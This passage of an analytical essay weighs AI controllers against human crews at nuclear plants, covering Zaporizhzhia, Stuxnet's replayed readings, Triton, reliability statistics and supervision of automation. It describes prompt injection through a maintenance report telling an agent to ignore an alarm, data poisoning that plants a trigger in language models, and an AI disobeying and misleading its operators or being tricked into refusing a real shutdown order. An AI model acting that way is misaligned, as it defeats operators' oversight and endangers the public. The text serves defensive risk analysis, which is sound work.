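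The third pillar requires staff to have "the capacity to make decisions free of undue pressure". An operator who expects punishment for a lost day of output may put off a shutdown or hide a mistake that colleagues could have corrected. Pressure can also make it unclear who is in charge. The IAEA warned in 2022 that Rosatom's senior experts could interfere with the normal chain of command and cause friction over decisions.

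An AI controller would not fear punishment, but an occupying army might be able to rewrite its instructions. The third pillar's equivalent for AI would require that only the plant's lawful operator can change the software, its training or the readings it receives. This would be hard to verify because someone could alter the software without leaving a visible sign, whereas inspectors at Zaporizhzhia can see the soldiers.

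### Attacks on other nuclear sites

Russian forces also seized Chernobyl in 2022, while more than 200 technical staff and guards were on site. Staff could not rotate for nearly four weeks, and the IAEA concluded that this increased the risk of human error, according to The Insider. In February 2025 a drone pierced the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor and started a fire that burned for three weeks. Ukrinform's *Chernobyl confinement loses key safety functions, comprehensive restoration needed* reports that the IAEA later found the shelter had lost its main safety functions.

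Attacks have also reached sites outside Ukraine. Russia said that a Ukrainian drone damaged a transformer at its Kursk plant in August 2025 and that one reactor had to halve its output. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites in Iran, including Natanz.

These attacks damaged buildings and electrical equipment, so whether people or AI were in control would have made little difference at first. It would matter afterwards, when someone has to work out what still works, make repairs and keep cooling the fuel.

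### How Stuxnet hid the damage

More than a decade earlier, Natanz had been the target of a very different attack, by malware called Stuxnet. The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at very high speed. Small industrial computers control their speed and the valves around them. The plant kept those computers off the internet, but Stuxnet still got into them, probably on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has acknowledged it.

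Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that it damaged centrifuges in two ways. An early version closed valves so that pressure built up inside them, and a later one changed how fast they spun. The early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack to both the control room and the plant's control program. The operators saw nothing unusual, and automatic alarms that used the same readings would not have been triggered. The whole campaign may have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges.

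The Halden crews who trusted a false valve indicator had other readings that could have revealed the leak. But Stuxnet's replayed readings all agreed with one another because they were recorded during normal operation. An autoencoder that checks sensors for consistency would probably have accepted them.

A program could look for readings that repeat exactly, since real sensors fluctuate, but an attacker who expected this could add variation. An independent measurement is a stronger defence. A vibration sensor with its own wiring and display could have shown a person or an AI system that the centrifuges were malfunctioning. The staff at Natanz also had evidence that was not on any screen. They had to remove broken centrifuges, so they knew that something was wrong, but they apparently did not know the cause.

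Attackers have also targeted protection equipment. In 2017, intruders used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because of a mistake in the intruders' code, and the investigation into the shutdown uncovered the attack. It therefore matters how well a protection system is isolated from everything else.

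### False data, altered software and lost links

A feedback controller keeps the measured power at its target, even when the measurement is wrong. If an attacker makes the reading two points too low, the controller will raise the reactor's real power until the reading reaches the target. A PID controller and a learned controller would both do this, and the display would show power at or near its target throughout. A person or AI system that compared the reading with the heat reaching the turbine might notice the difference.

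Text can also mislead language-model agents, because they may not reliably distinguish information from instructions. For example, a maintenance report might contain a request to ignore a certain alarm, and an agent reading the report might treat it as a command. An operator would probably find the request odd and ask who wrote it.

Tampering can begin before a model reaches the plant. An attacker who alters some training data could teach a model to behave normally except when a particular pattern appears, and ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include it. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 altered documents were enough to create such a trigger in language models of several sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show how easily someone could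 hide a dangerous command in a plant controller.

Attackers can also tamper with software later, through an update. Plants install updates because they trust the supplier, so an attacker who gets into the supplier's systems could reach every plant that uses its product. Refusing all updates would leave known weaknesses unrepaired. Human crews have no real equivalent to this vulnerability, because a new procedure must pass through instructors and operators, who may object to a step that makes no sense.

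Remote control adds the risk of losing contact. When a link fails, the equipment at the plant can keep following its last instructions, hand control to people or a controller on site, or shut down. Shutting down is often the safest choice for a single reactor, but it lets anyone who can cut the link turn off the plant. If the attack is on the grid, a shutdown also removes electricity when hospitals and other nuclear plants may need it most.

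In a December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors, intruders took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the companies needed to control their substations remotely. Workers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A company that had automated this work and let the workers go would have had a much longer blackout.

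### Government guidance on AI in industrial control

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as valves and breakers. The main government guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

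The guidance's four principles are that organisations should understand the risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in safety and security measures. The risks CISA names include models that drift over time, so that they no longer match the equipment, and AI that bypasses a safety process. Cyber Compliance Watch lists human oversight and incident response plans among the measures under the fourth principle.

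The principles are broad enough for many industries, and the American Hospital Association (2025) recommends them to hospitals for heating and life-safety systems. They do not provide a pass-or-fail test for a reactor controller.

Human oversight is a sensible protection against a faulty or hacked model, but it works only if the overseer is free to act. At an occupied plant, the person with authority to override the AI would be the obvious person to threaten. An incident plan would therefore need to cover the loss of trustworthy supervisors as well as the AI, and provide enough trained people to run the plant without it.

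### Crews and AI compared

| Pressure | Crew | AI | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Threats can work on operators and their families | Feels no fear, but its administrators do | Reports from Zaporizhzhia for crews, reasoning for AI |
| Fatigue | Worsens when nobody can relieve a shift | None, though the people who maintain it get tired | Chernobyl for crews, reasoning for AI |
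| Evacuation | Staff may have to shelter or leave | Can keep running while power and equipment last | Events for crews, reasoning for AI |
| Deception | False readings can mislead a whole crew | Vulnerable to the same readings, and sometimes to hidden text | Halden and Stuxnet for crews and conventional automation, mostly reasoning for AI |
| Loss of power | Can still do some work by hand | Stops when its computers do | Fukushima for crews, reasoning for AI |
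| Insider action | One person can do serious harm, but colleagues may notice | One person with the right access could alter every copy | Mostly reasoning |
| Dangerous order | Can refuse, sometimes at great personal cost | Can refuse only until someone changes the software | A few events for crews, reasoning for AI |

AI has its clearest advantage when staff must take cover. In July 2025 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost outside power for almost four hours after debris from an intercepted drone triggered the protection equipment at a substation. The staff there were sheltering from an air raid at the time. An automatic system might have checked the equipment and reconnected the lines sooner, but someone would still have had to make sure that damage from the debris didn't make reconnecting them dangerous.

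Insider action is the hardest case to judge. A crew member can sabotage a plant, and colleagues in the control room may miss it, as they miss many honest mistakes. Someone with access to an AI system's software could do harm remotely, at a time they choose. Plants can require two people to approve every change to the software, as they do for some work on sensitive equipment, but this fails if an attacker coerces both.

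### Who would control an AI that cannot be frightened?

Soldiers cannot frighten an AI controller, which is an advantage in dangerous settings such as Zaporizhzhia, where fear has been a real problem. But the occupiers there controlled the buildings, computers and communications, and if they had also obtained the passwords for an AI controller, they could have run the plant with far less help from its staff. Before the war, 159 people held the licences needed to operate the reactors. An army has to frighten or persuade many of them to cooperate, whereas with an AI controller it might need only a few administrators.

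The lawful operator could keep the passwords off site, for example in a secure office in the capital. But the occupiers could cut the link to the plant, as they did with other communications in March 2022, leaving the AI to run on its last instructions without updates or repairs. They could still alter its sensors, because they would control the building. AI would therefore probably be most useful in a short attack from outside, when the staff have to shelter but no attacker has reached the software. A long occupation would remove most of that advantage.

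People can also refuse orders. Hundreds of Zaporizhzhia's employees refused to sign Russian contracts and lost their jobs and, by Ukrainian accounts, sometimes their freedom. The plant lost experienced staff as a result. These employees were refusing contracts, however, and there appears to be no public account of a crew there refusing an order to operate a reactor dangerously.

On 12 March 2011, the head office told Masao Yoshida, the superintendent of the Fukushima plant, to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 because the prime minister's office had not approved it. Yoshida repeated the order aloud so that the head office would hear it over the video link, but he had already told a colleague to ignore it, and the pumping continued. Most people who have studied the accident think he was right to keep pumping.

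An AI system that did the same would alarm its developers, because safety tests try to detect systems that disobey their operators and mislead them about it. Designers could allow the system to refuse openly and explain why, but an attacker might then convince it that the real operators were impostors, so that it rejected a genuine order to shut down. A system that could not refuse would carry out any order from whoever had the password.

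## What it takes to show that AI is more reliable

An AI system could make fewer mistakes than a crew and still make a plant more dangerous, if its mistakes came at worse moments. A fair comparison therefore has to measure how much harm the errors do as well as how many there are. A few hundred trials can show that AI beats crews at some routine tasks, but showing that it meets a plant's safety targets could take millions or even billions.

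### How fewer errors can do more harm

Probabilistic risk assessment treats each scenario separately, and the same approach works for comparing AI with a crew:

risk = sum over all situations of (frequency × probability of failure × consequence)

Here is how the sum might look for one plant, with made-up numbers:

| Situation | Times a year | Cost of a failure | Crew fails | AI fails | Crew's average cost per year | AI's average cost per year |
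|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine adjustment | 1,000 | $1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Minor fault | 10 | $100,000 | 2% | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Serious emergency | 0.01 | $1 billion | 10% | 50% | $1 million | $5 million |

The crew makes about 10.2 errors a year and the AI about 1.2, but the AI's errors cost nearly five times as much in total. Almost all of the cost comes from an emergency that happens once a century. The AI's better routine work saves $9,000 a year, but that saving would disappear if its failure rate in emergencies rose by a tenth of a percentage point.

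Other numbers would favour the AI. An assistant that made more routine errors than the crew could still lower the total if it found leaks that the crew missed. Routine errors can also start emergencies. If one in 1,000 did so, the crew's ten errors a year would double the number of emergencies, and the totals would be about $2.0 million for the crew and $5.5 million for the AI. In a real plant, the failure rates in the bottom row would matter most and are the hardest to measure.

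### When 94 reactors run the same software

The formula does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Suppose each of the 94 US reactors has a 0.001 chance of a serious control failure in a given year. The table compares a fleet whose failures are independent with one where a shared fault causes every failure.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 0.094 | 0.094 |
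| Chance of at least one | 1 − 0.999^94, or about 9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of three or more | About 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 94 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several components or plants at once. If the harm from each failure added up, both fleets would carry the same risk, but 94 simultaneous failures would probably do far more than 94 times the harm of one. American reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, so losing them all could black out large areas and cut off the outside power that the reactors need for cooling. Emergency teams and spare pumps would also have to cover every site at the same time.

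A shared fault can cause widespread failure even after years of excellent service. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 1990. Then a bug in software that AT&T had installed across its long-distance network made switches crash repeatedly for about nine hours.

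Human crews aren't fully independent either. They learn from similar procedures and simulators, and the false valve indicator at Halden misled all seven crews that saw it. Still, crews differ from one another more than copies of a program do. A clear advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, whereas the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

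Using two different AI models would help, but probably less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

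If two models each fail in 1% of cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one case in 10,000. But if all the failures fall among the hardest tenth of cases, each model fails in 10% of those. Even if the failures are independent within that tenth, both models will fail in 1% of it, or one in 1,000 of all cases. Models trained on the same data may fail together even more often.

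### What a clean record proves

If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

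95% upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so supporting the same claim takes over 50% more trials.

Korean crews in digital control rooms had an estimated error rate of 1.36% when operating switches. An AI system could show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower by completing about 220 trials without an error, but a good system might well fail this test. If its true error rate were half the crews', it would have only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allowed a few errors would be fairer.

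The comparison also requires knowing the crews' error rate. The Korean records leave their error rate in diagnosis so uncertain that an AI system could diagnose 300 faults without a mistake and still not have shown that it was better.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Testing an AI on three million small variations of one coolant leak would provide little evidence of how it would handle a different kind of accident. The effective number of trials may be closer to the number of distinct situations than to the number of runs.

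### Rates per answer, per demand and per hour

Bye contrasts 94% accuracy with the failure rates that nuclear process control requires, which he puts "in the area of 10E-6". In computer notation, 10E-6 is 10 × 10^−6, or one in 100,000, but he probably means one in a million. He also doesn't say whether the rate is per hour, per year or per demand.

It makes a great difference whether a failure rate is measured per demand or per hour. A system that is needed once a year and fails once in a million demands would fail once in a million years on average. A controller that runs continuously and fails once in a million hours would fail about once in 114 years, or almost once a year across 94 reactors.

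The 94% is the share of answers that are right. A wrong answer does not necessarily cause a plant failure, because the crew may reject it or other equipment may prevent harm. Comparing the 6% error rate directly with one in a million would therefore misleadingly suggest that AI has to become 60,000 times more reliable.

Protection systems have clearer targets, which engineers state as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails to act when needed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report a target of one in 10 million for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British pressurised-water reactor, and one in a billion for the proposed UK version of the EPR, a newer design. In their 1993 paper, they cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands,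 so designers had to get the rest of the reliability from other equipment.

The rule of 3 ÷ *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to support each claim:

| Claim about the failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.36% | Korean crews operating a switch | About 220 |
| Below 0.2% | Korean crews checking an indicator | 1,500 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | British limit on claims for software | 30,000 |
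| Below 1 in a million | Bye's figure, if it is per demand | 3 million |
| Below 1 in 10 million | Sizewell B protection system | 30 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | Proposed UK EPR protection system | 3 billion |

### Why testing runs out

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI. A common target for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure counts only one critical system per aircraft, and each aircraft has many.

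They calculated what a clean record implies if testers have no other reason to think a program good or bad. After a time *T* without failure,

chance of a further time *t* without failure = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 99% chance of running through the next year, it would need to have run for 99 years without failing. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

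Running many copies of a system at once speeds up testing, but not enough to verify very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They found that 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

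Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold during debugging, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

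This last point is a particular problem for learned controllers, because retraining can alter every number in a neural network. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, developers of systems that keep learning while in use would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which is infeasible in most cases.

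### Simulation and the doubts that remain

Butler and Finelli identified an exception that matters for reactors. If a system rarely has to act, testers can run through its decisions much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would still take over a million years to test to the airliner standard. One that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years, and one that receives one a month would take 16 days. They warned that each input usually takes longer to test in systems that receive inputs less often, and that someone has to check each answer.

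Many emergency decisions are rare enough to fit this exception. Suppose an AI system has to decide when to start feed and bleed, and each accident takes ten minutes to simulate. Simulating three million accidents would take 57 years on one computer, but three weeks on 1,000.

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They argued that the main doubt is then about the test itself, including the simulator and the program that marks the answers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the simulator hides a weakness that would make the AI fail one time in ten. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, to the estimated failure probability, and three million more runs on the same simulator would not reduce that amount.

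Judging whether a test was passed may be harder for AI than for older software. Adelard notes that current AI generally lacks a specification of how it should behave, which limits what testing can achieve. A program can easily check whether a valve closed in time, but it is much harder to write one that decides, millions of times, whether a language model gave a crew sensible advice.

### Earlier experience, proof and gradual use

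Testers rarely start out knowing nothing. A company might have used the same method to build ten successful controllers, which is some reason to trust the eleventh. For someone who started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of another success of (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%. That is useful evidence but far too weak for a target of one in a million, and the estimate assumes that the new controller resembles the old ones.

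Expert judgment can fill some of the gap. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect it to remain part of safety arguments because people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. But small doubts matter a great deal. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and the remaining 1% of doubt includes the possibility that it always fails, the lowest failure rate anyone can safely claim is about 1%.

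Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who think that assigning probabilities to design faults encourages self-delusion, and who would rather demand better engineering. Civil aviation's software guidance similarly set out good practice without stating a failure rate. Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

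Littlewood and Strigini write that they never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although others often credit them with one. A protection system with a few lines of code is easier to assess than a national air traffic control system. Likewise, a tank controller is easier to assess than a language-model agent.

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which testing cannot do. Engineers might prove that a program limiting an AI's commands never lets a control drum turn faster than half a degree per second. But the proof applies to a formal description, which the sensors or the reactor may not match. It also requires a precise statement of what the system should do, which is easy to write for a speed limit but not for diagnosing an accident correctly. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that no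 real application was yet simple enough for nearly complete assurance. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Gradual use in real plants would avoid the doubts about simulators. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could face less demanding requirements early in their working life, if the people responsible openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. But showing that an AI controller causes a serious failure less than once in 1,000 reactor-years would take about 3,000 reactor-years without such a failure, or 32 years across all 94 US reactors. Any major update in that time could restart the count.

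An AI system could also run beside the crew with no connection to the controls, so that engineers could compare its choices with the crew's. This would be safer, but most of the data would come from uneventful days. If each US reactor shut down automatically once every two years, collecting data from 300 shutdowns would take more than six years.

### What Waymo could measure

There is enough data on driverless cars to compare them with human drivers. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, and covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It matched the human figures to the same cities, vehicle types and road types, and found that Waymo's taxis had significantly fewer crashes that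 caused injuries, set off airbags or seriously hurt someone.

The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% interval, 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly worse. This breakdown is important because a low average could have hidden an increase in one kind of crash, which is the objection behind the dollar example.

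Waymo's more recent figures cover 271 million miles through June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company says it still has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, even with no deaths, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles to rule out a rate of one per 100 million.

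Researchers who don't work for Waymo reached the same broad conclusion with a different method. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of individual crashes and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than people over about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. *Rise of the machines* is a preprint, and its method depends on the researchers' judgment.

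The human benchmark for driving is easier to beat than a reactor crew would be. It includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive ones drive. Licensed reactor operators are a small, selected group who train regularly and work under supervision.

Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, so they show that its cars have been safer on average, but not that the next version will be. To judge the next version, the company relies on a safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's record is also little evidence about other companies' cars, since most companies don't publish the miles they drive.

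Reactors lack this kind of data. No power reactor has an AI controller with a record to examine, and plants don't count every successful human action outside the simulator. The events that matter most are also much rarer. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, enough for a fairly precise rate, whereas a whole national fleet of reactors may go decades without a core melt. Counting small mistakes would help only if they predicted large ones, which they may not do in a reactor.

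Researchers can compare the kinds of errors AI and humans make without knowing how many attempts each made. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated and human drivers. This requires no mileage data, so the comparison covers every company that files reports. Nuclear regulators could use event reports in the same way to check, for example, whether wrong actions make up a larger share of AI errors than of human errors. That would help them decide which errors to guard against, but it would not show whether AI or humans were more reliable.

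### How much proof to ask for

The claim that "AI is safer than operators" is too vague to test. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state which property it covers and under what conditions. A better claim might be that Lee and Kim's startup controller exceeds the limit on startup rate in fewer than one run in 1,000 when its sensors are working and power is below 8%. Showing this would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, which seems manageable on a fast simulator.

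Bye argues that safety requirements should not change with the technology. If a plant's risk assessment assumes that the crew fails to switch the emergency pumps to a second water source one time in 100, an AI system that takes over the job should need a demonstrably lower failure rate under the same conditions. Analysts would then add the risk of a fault shared with other plants.

Even a requirement to be no worse than the current arrangement can be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm system that might miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Its effect on safety would depend on how operators responded.

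The best chance of showing that AI is more reliable is on tasks that people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk because surgeons fail fairly often. In the complex tube rupture at Halden, half the crews failed to isolate the leak in time. Eleven successes in a row would show that an AI system's failure rate was below 25%. Developers could easily prepare a system for one known scenario, so the eleven tests should be different accidents of similar difficulty that they have not seen.

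Demanding too much proof can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument is strong for American roads, where about 40,000 people die each year. It is much weaker for nuclear plants, where crews' mistakes harm almost nobody in a typical year but a single accident could force thousands of people from their homes. So it is reasonable to ask for stronger proof before replacing a reactor crew than before allowing a driverless taxi, at least for tasks where a mistake could damage the core.

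## What happens when people supervise automation

A common answer to doubts about AI is to have a person check its work. How much this helps depends on what share of the AI's errors the person catches. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the AI was wrong. But supervisors have saved aircraft from faults designers had not foreseen. They can do so only with the time, information, skill and authority to step in.

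### Why two small error rates do not simply multiply

Suppose an AI system errs once in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor misses one error in 100. If the supervisor's lapses have nothing to do with the AI's errors, one decision in 100,000 goes wrong unnoticed:

unnoticed error rate = AI's error rate × share of the AI's errors that the supervisor misses

The second term describes how the supervisor performs when the AI has just made a mistake, and the supervisor may perform much worse then than usual. If the supervisor misses half of the AI's errors, one decision in 2,000 goes wrong unnoticed. The supervisor has still halved the error rate, but a risk assessment that assumed one in 100,000 would understate it by a factor of 50.

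The supervisor's miss rate can rise because the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the supervisor. A stuck gauge that misleads the AI will probably mislead a person who reads the same gauge. The AI's errors are also rare, so someone who reviews 20 decisions a shift would see one about once in 50 shifts, and after weeks of correct answers would be tempted to approve the next one without checking. Korean crews in digital control rooms left 87% of their own execution errors uncorrected, so a supervisor who missed only 1% of the AI's errors would be exceptional.

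Supervisors can also add errors by overriding correct decisions. Suppose the supervisor who misses half of the AI's errors also wrongly overrides one correct decision in 1,000. The combined error rate is then 0.0005 + 0.001, or 1.5 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the AI alone. The supervisor might still reduce the risk if the unnecessary overrides did little harm, for example by only shutting down a reactor that could have kept running.

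### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Psychologists understood many of these problems long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators to do whatever the designers could not automate. That work typically includes watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

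People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

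People also have difficulty checking a computer's decisions if it uses more information than they can handle and decides faster than they can. The supervisor can then judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". An AI system that diagnosed faults from hundreds of readings would put its supervisor in the same position.

An operator who takes over from automation needs situation awareness, an understanding of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. Operators who controlled plants by hand built this as they worked, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring starts with much less. Automation can also hide a growing fault. If a tank leaks, a controller may hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve further, and the level will not drop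 until the valve is fully open.

Manual skill fades too. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something is already wrong. The first supervisors of an automated plant have skills from years of manual work, but their successors do not. Bye raises the same concern about a generation that has only reviewed AI's work.

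Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most operator training, because its operators get so little practice. Nuclear crews already train regularly in simulators, which should slow the loss of skill. *Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with examples but does not measure how large these effects are.

### Do people cope worse when more is automated?

The main attempt to measure the effects is a 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA), according to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree means the machine does more of the task, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

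Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and from worst to best performance. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to take over, across nine. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also tended to be worse with more automation.

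The harm after a breakdown seemed much greater when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The average for that comparison was −0.90, but it appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same research group. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and rankings show the direction of an effect but not how many more errors people made.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which studied licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex plants.

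Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment varied the automation of a computerised procedure system, but the fault was in a valve and the procedure system itself never failed. They also pointed out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. In the test of situation awareness, operators had to say which readings were important, but not what their current values were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

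The objection about the valve is strong. The experiment suggests that working automation does not stop a crew from handling a fault in the plant, but it does not show what happens when the automation itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lumberjack effect is still unproven in real workplaces.

Evidence from railway signalling also favours automation in complex work. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe found that the highest level of automation gave the lowest workload, even during disruptions, and the most consistent performance. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems are too unpredictable for anyone to deduce operators' performance from experiments like the 18 in the meta-analysis.

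### Automation errors in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes an NRC experiment in which the automation did make mistakes. The 31 participants, who had no experience of running a nuclear plant, worked through two 45-step versions of an emergency. At each step an automated tool offered an assessment, such as whether a valve was open, and the participant approved or rejected it. Six of the 45 outputs were wrong. The researchers had told participants that the tool was highly reliable but not perfect.

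Participants averaged 94% accuracy on the 17 steps that required a single check and 97% on the 20 steps that involved power changes. Each set included two wrong outputs. Someone who approved every output would have scored 88% and 90%, so participants caught some of the errors.

These averages also put an upper bound on how many errors the participants missed. Even if all their mistakes came from approving wrong outputs, they approved at most 47% of the wrong outputs on the single checks and at most 27% on the power changes. The power changes were easier to supervise because participants only had to compare the suggested rate with a limit of 50 megawatts a minute.

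Accuracy was lowest, at 83%, on steps that required watching one gauge for five minutes. As a side task, participants had to acknowledge when any of twelve other gauges fell below 20%, and they caught only 58% of these drops. Real supervision could be even harder, because the tool was wrong at about one step in eight, often enough to keep people suspicious, while a good AI system might be wrong at one step in a thousand.

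In an earlier experiment, Watkins and colleagues compared automation that waits for approval with automation that goes ahead unless someone objects. Participants responded faster when the automation went ahead by default, but their workload was higher on some measures. The researchers suggest this was because participants had to keep track of how long they had left to object.

### The NRC's analysis of automated startups

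Park and colleagues, whose 2024 research letter for the NRC reports the Korean error rates, also examined automation. They used data from Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that one person operates. Twenty licensed operators and 20 students took part, and each of the three startup scenarios included 15 people from each group. One was fully automatic, one used manual rod control, and one used manual feedwater control.

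The researchers marked each task as automated or manual, and as an error or not. They then tested whether automation was related to error, using a correlation and a logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of an event.

| Group | Correlation between automation and error | Regression coefficient | Significant at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.066 | 2.651 | Yes |
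| Students | 0.094 | 4.119 | Yes |
| Licensed operators | 0.035 | 1.683 | No |

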